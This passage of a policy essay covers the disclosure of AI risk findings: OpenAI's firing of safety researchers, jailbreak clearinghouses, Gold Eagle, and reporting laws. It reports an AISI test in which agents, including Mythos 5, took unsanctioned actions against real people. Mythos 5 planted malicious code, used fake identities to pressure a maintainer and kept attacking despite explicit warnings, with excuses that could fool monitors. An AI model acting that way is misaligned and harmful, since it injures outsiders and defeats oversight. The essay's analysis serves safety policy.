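Their best argument is that claims about catastrophe are hard to check. A company that calls its own model dangerous may be advertising how powerful it is. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August 2026 that models had attacked real people during its tests, some commentators wondered whether it was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. When the evidence is secret, outsiders have to decide whether to believe such a claim without checking it, and if they always believe it, the people who hold the evidence get to decide what everyone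 else may discuss.

The demand for proof is reasonable, but the proof doesn't have to be public. Before asking researchers to stay silent, a developer could let someone with no stake in the outcome see all the evidence and report whether it supports the claim.

### The OpenAI dismissals

The debate about whether hackers should publish only matters for what they can find. Outsiders usually can't read a company's internal logs, test its unreleased models or switch off the filters on its released ones. Employees and invited testers therefore have much of the best evidence about loss of control, and they could lose their salaries, contracts or continued access by publishing it.

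In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for better whistleblower protections. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their view that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They also said broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

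The issue returned in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of how its agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

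OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons for the firings or connect them to METR or Hugging Face. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

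The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that he lost his job because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that IT never completed her request to remove it. Balesni said he believed all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

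On 8 October they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. In it they denied leaking to *The Information*, a technology news site, concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its latest Astra model. They also wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both sides may be partly right. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, some of which could help attackers, and may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees.

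OpenAI could still explain the rules in more detail without discussing anyone's case. Otherwise, the remaining staff have to guess what they may tell an outside auditor, and the safest choice is to say very little. This could happen even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals. The researchers wrote that their abrupt removal was already making colleagues afraid to speak up.

METR had already released a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, so the dismissals did not stop it from reporting on that incident. The letter focused more on future audits, warning that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access.

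### AISI's report on its own test

AISI's incident shows how similar knowledge can reach the public with much less conflict. In July 2026 the institute was testing seven models' hacking skills on simulated networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

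In the worst incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

The institute noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, terminated the runs within an hour of the alert and published its findings on 4 August. It told GitHub, which hosted the project, before going public. In AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It also admitted that, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope.

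On 23 October, AISI (2026) announced a second report on why the model had behaved this way. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it might have believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access.

During long tasks, software periodically summarizes a model's earlier work, and the model continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They let the model continue the task from there, and separately asked it whether an attack would be acceptable.

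With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models compared, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people.

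The models also gave poor reasons for believing that people were simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers use such assistants. Such reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as the model. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic, from which the company concluded that its monitor would probably have accepted Mythos 5's excuses.

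A model may notice that it is in a simulation, which weakens these experiments and all other demonstrations of loss of control. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it noticed too often. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models, but perhaps partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested. The researchers still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because in the July incident a model called real people simulated.

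AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers from each organisation would read the full transcripts, while a larger group would read versions without the sensitive information. The two organisations wrote separate analyses and published them on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. AISI's total of ten also includes a run involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

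Publishing was easier for AISI than it would have been for a developer, because AISI sells no models and part of its job is to tell the public about risks. Its openness still deserves some credit, because it had its own mistakes to hide and it relies on developers for the special access its tests require.

However, AISI could not have counted on keeping the incident quiet, because the maintainer had seen the malicious code and the agents had left public messages on GitHub. In OpenAI's case too, the victim went public first. If a model deceives its developer entirely inside the developer's systems, there may be no outside victim to notice, and the public will depend on people in positions like Korbak's to report it.

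## What governments and clearinghouses could add

Reporting a finding does not oblige anyone to act on it. A developer can refuse to accept reports, as Meta does with jailbreaks. It can accept a report and never fix the problem, or fix its own model without warning rivals whose models fail in the same way. It can also keep selling a model it ought to withdraw. Disclosure norms also cannot stop a finder who is determined to publish a dangerous method.

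A government could settle the first four matters by law. The last is harder to settle that way, at least after the finder has told someone else. Legal action silenced the speakers who had found weaknesses in Boston's subway tickets and Cisco's routers, but their slides spread anyway.

Five bodies, two of which are only proposals, would each take on part of this work.

| Body | Who can report, and what | Grading | Power to compel | Secrecy |
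|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE-AI, which sends reports to CERT/CC and others | Anyone, anonymously if they like; any flaw | Left to the recipients | None | Keeps no copy by default; the reporter chooses the recipients |
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Member companies | No public method | None that is public | Stays among members; no public figures on use |
| Clearinghouse proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Users and outside researchers, after identity checks; jailbreaks | A common rubric, with outside specialists | None | A limited embargo, then publication without the harmful answers and full prompts |
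| Government process proposed by CNAS | Anyone with a new jailbreak | CAISI and the NSA, on four axes | The government could go as far as cutting off public access | Officials authorise publication |
| Gold Eagle, set up under the US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Companies, researchers and agencies; software vulnerabilities | Checks reports and ranks them by urgency | None | No published confidentiality rules at launch |

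The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only one designed for rivals to warn each other directly, but an outside researcher can't submit a finding to it.

### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is an open-source online form for reporting problems with AI systems. Longpre and colleagues designed it after comparing 12 existing reporting channels run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Only CERT's and Google's forms asked whether the finder had published the problem or was about to, which a developer needs to know to judge how much time it has.

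The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question ends the normal process, because merely possessing such evidence can be a crime, and the reporter gets directions to the right authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow, so someone reporting an accidental failure doesn't have to answer questions about attackers. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

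FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can just download it, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. If the report names a model, FLARE-AI automatically adds the relevant recipients, and the reporter can change the selection.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Security researchers also used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They complained about ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option, and the team fixed these. This was a sensible test of whether people can fill in the form, but nobody has yet tested whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

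The form also needs to change before anyone uses it to report the most dangerous findings. Its opening questions single out child sexual abuse material but not weapons. The automatic list of recipients can include incident databases, which do not need a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a model. A fourth opening question, about weapons, could limit such reports to the affected developers and a government tester.

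### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

FLARE-AI delivers reports but can't make recipients read them. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have staff to follow up each report. They would verify the finder's identity, grade the jailbreak with help from specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. They would also help developers share defences, for instance by securely storing examples for training classifiers. After the embargo, the finder would receive public credit and a bounty funded by the participating companies. The clearinghouse would publish statistics for each model on the number of jailbreaks found, their severity and how long they took to fix.

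A clearinghouse would largely solve the problem of telling rivals about findings, and it would stop developers from assessing their own failures. It would put pressure on slow developers only indirectly, by making their repair times look bad beside everyone else's, and a company could avoid even that by not joining. Members would be paying the body that judged them, so the clearinghouse would need income that one angry member couldn't take away.

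The identity checks would deter some finders, because someone who broke a developer's usage policy to find a jailbreak may want to stay anonymous. But a clearinghouse that receives weapons instructions has good reason to know who is sending them. It could learn the finder's name and keep it from the developers.

CNAS would have the government, through CAISI and the NSA, test and grade reported jailbreaks and meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead. If a jailbreak was dangerous, the government could limit the model to users with verified identities instead of ending public access. It could also warn likely victims and help them prepare, for example by helping hospitals strengthen their networks if a jailbreak made attacks on them easier.

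Government testers can probably do the technical work. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The proposal that officials authorise public disclosure is more doubtful. CNAS does not explain what would happen to a researcher who published without permission, or what the public would learn if a finding embarrassed the government.

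### Gold Eagle

The US government has already set up a clearinghouse, but for software vulnerabilities. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. Its job is to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, check the findings and help distribute patches, but the order does not mention jailbreaks.

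The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from other departments. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day.

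According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm K&L Gates, Gold Eagle collects vulnerability reports produced with AI and passes selected ones to VINCE, the online system that CERT/CC has used since 2020. CERT/CC's staff then contact the vendors as they would for any other vulnerability. CERT/CC belongs to a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the Defense Department sponsors. Such centres must be independent and generally may not compete with private companies, which makes it easier for companies to trust them with secrets. But they must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, so a company can't be sure that its report will stay at the university.

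A month after the launch, experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) disagreed about whether it was needed. Alex Stamos thought private companies were doing the work well and that the government should instead restore staff to CISA, its cyber defence agency. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought the government could help by telling people about a vulnerability and how to respond to it. Katie Moussouris thought it would be valuable to check reports and remove duplicates before they reached maintainers, but said CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Her firm, Luta Security, used the phrase "an organism without a digestive system" in a separate post to describe a disclosure programme without the internal capacity to process reports.

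That shortage matters for AI risk findings too, because FLARE-AI sends reports to CERT/CC. A weapons-related jailbreak could wait behind thousands of software bugs that other models had found. Money for more analysts is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

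Companies also want to know that sharing won't get them sued. A 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information can protect them from liability, antitrust claims and public records requests. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that the law's liability protections ran only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries wanted them extended through 2035. K&L Gates warns that even while the law is in force, companies shouldn't assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the government. A jailbreak that produces information about pathogens might not be covered either, since it isn't obviously a cyber threat.

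Some developers may give the government jailbreak reports voluntarily. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the resulting safeguards and take part in Gold Eagle. It also wants "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers. Such regulation would suit Anthropic, which has already made these commitments and would like its rivals to be held to them too, but it is right that one company's promise doesn't cover the others.

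The same executive order invites developers to give officials up to 30 days' access to powerful models before other trusted partners get them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section establishing it authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days after the president signed the order, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how that action affects companies' willingness to comply. A developer deciding whether to show officials a jailbreak now has to consider that the government might shut down the model.

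### What the law already requires

Several laws in California and the EU oblige companies to report to public authorities. Most of them apply only after something has gone wrong.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police |
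| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest; the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 | National authorities |
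| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents | A warning within 24 hours, details within 72, a final report later | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |

As enacted in September 2025, California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three are unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real; and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

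Only the category about deception clearly covers a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. If Barton-Cooper sent xAI his report of a chemical weapons jailbreak today, SB 53 would not require the company to answer him, fix the model or tell the state, unless somebody suffered harm.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who wants legal protection would do better to contact the attorney general, although METR might understand the evidence more quickly.

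The EU's definition of a serious incident likewise depends on harm, such as a death, major damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act's duty to report still applies to it.

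The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a rule about findings. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report an exploited vulnerability even if they don't know of any serious damage. This duty probably doesn't cover a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, since the Act deals mainly with products and leaves most standalone online services to other laws. It also doesn't apply to a vulnerability that only an honest finder knows about.

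None of these laws requires a developer to tell its competitors about a jailbreak. A legislature could close much of the gap with a narrow rule requiring developers to accept reports of severe jailbreaks, acknowledge them within a few days and inform a clearinghouse, even if no one had been harmed. The rule would need to define "severe" clearly, or companies would either report nothing or send the clearinghouse too many reports of minor failures.

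### Two warnings from software

Governments have tried to control dangerous security knowledge before, and a badly worded rule can hurt the people it should protect. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member countries according to Kahn, is a voluntary agreement on export controls for technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software". Luta Security explains that the wording was broad enough to cover vulnerability disclosure and incident response too. A researcher who wanted to send details of an attack to a vendor in another country could have faced a long wait for permission.

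The US Commerce Department then proposed its own version of the controls. Yang's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Software Export Controls* described researchers' fear that they could no longer share information across borders, but also quoted Moussouris's view that the situation was less dire than outsiders believed. She spent years on the US team that renegotiated the controls and eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

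Moussouris has compared the Fable 5 order to Wassenaar. The comparison is fair in that both cut off defenders along with attackers, but it doesn't show that every control is a mistake. A law on AI risk findings could exempt reports to affected developers and approved testers from the start, so that researchers don't have to negotiate for years to get that exemption.

Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also restrict publication before a patch exists and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

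In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found the Log4Shell vulnerability and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected software, as coordinated disclosure recommends. The ministry then suspended a cooperation agreement with the division for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

Under a 48-hour rule, the state will usually learn of a vulnerability before the vendor has a patch. Its hackers could use the vulnerability in the meantime, while the vendor's foreign customers know nothing about it. The EU's rule also sends unpatched vulnerabilities to the authorities, but the risk is smaller because it covers only those that attackers are already exploiting, so an agency would gain less by misusing the reports.

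### Hoarding, politics and improvising

Hackers have good reason to worry about giving findings to the NSA, which defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world using a Windows exploit that had leaked from the agency. The NSA had reportedly known about the vulnerability for years without telling Microsoft.

A US national security agency has little reason to hoard jailbreaks of American models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, directs officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. An agency with authorised access to a powerful model gains little from a secret way past its public safeguards. It might well want to keep a jailbreak of a hosted foreign model secret, though.

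Theft is the more likely problem. Moussouris called a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities a "juicy target", and the Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about sensitive details of AI models. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that an intruder got into systems at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in late November. That bureau is part of the Treasury, which is in charge of Gold Eagle. The CIA and the FBI had also suffered recent breaches. These reports are worrying, although none of them involves Gold Eagle itself.

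A clearinghouse for jailbreaks could reduce this risk by storing only the model's name, the kind of harm, the severity grade and the relevant dates, which are enough to track a repair. The working method could stay with the finder, the affected developers and the laboratory that tests it. Someone who stole the database would learn which models had failed but would still have to work out how to jailbreak them.

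Political interference is harder to prevent. An administration could exaggerate a jailbreak of a model from a company it dislikes and ignore the same failure in a favoured company's model. Critics suspected something like this in the Fable 5 case. A standing process would not remove the temptation, and CNAS acknowledges that its testers would only inform the government's decisions. But if testers had to try each jailbreak on every major model and publish the grades, officials would find it harder to single out one company without explaining why.

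Having no process gives officials even more freedom, as the hasty order against Fable 5 showed. If the danger had been real, improvising could have done just as much harm by delaying the warning. Amazon's warning reached the Treasury Secretary only because its chief executive could speak to him, and a graduate student with the same evidence would probably still have been trying to find out whom to contact.

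A standing process seems safer than improvising, as long as no single agency receives the findings, judges them and decides the punishment. An independent body such as CERT/CC, with enough staff, could take in reports and warn developers. CAISI could do the testing, and the NSA could lend experts when necessary but would not keep the files. In an emergency, officials could restrict a model immediately, but the restriction would end after perhaps two weeks unless the testers confirmed the danger and published a grade.

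Such a process would still have limited reach. The United States can order an American company to withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and it has little power over a developer in China. The clearinghouse could warn that developer about a jailbreak, as CERT/CC would warn a foreign software vendor. But sending the method abroad might break export rules, so any law creating the clearinghouse would have to specify whether its staff may send that warning.
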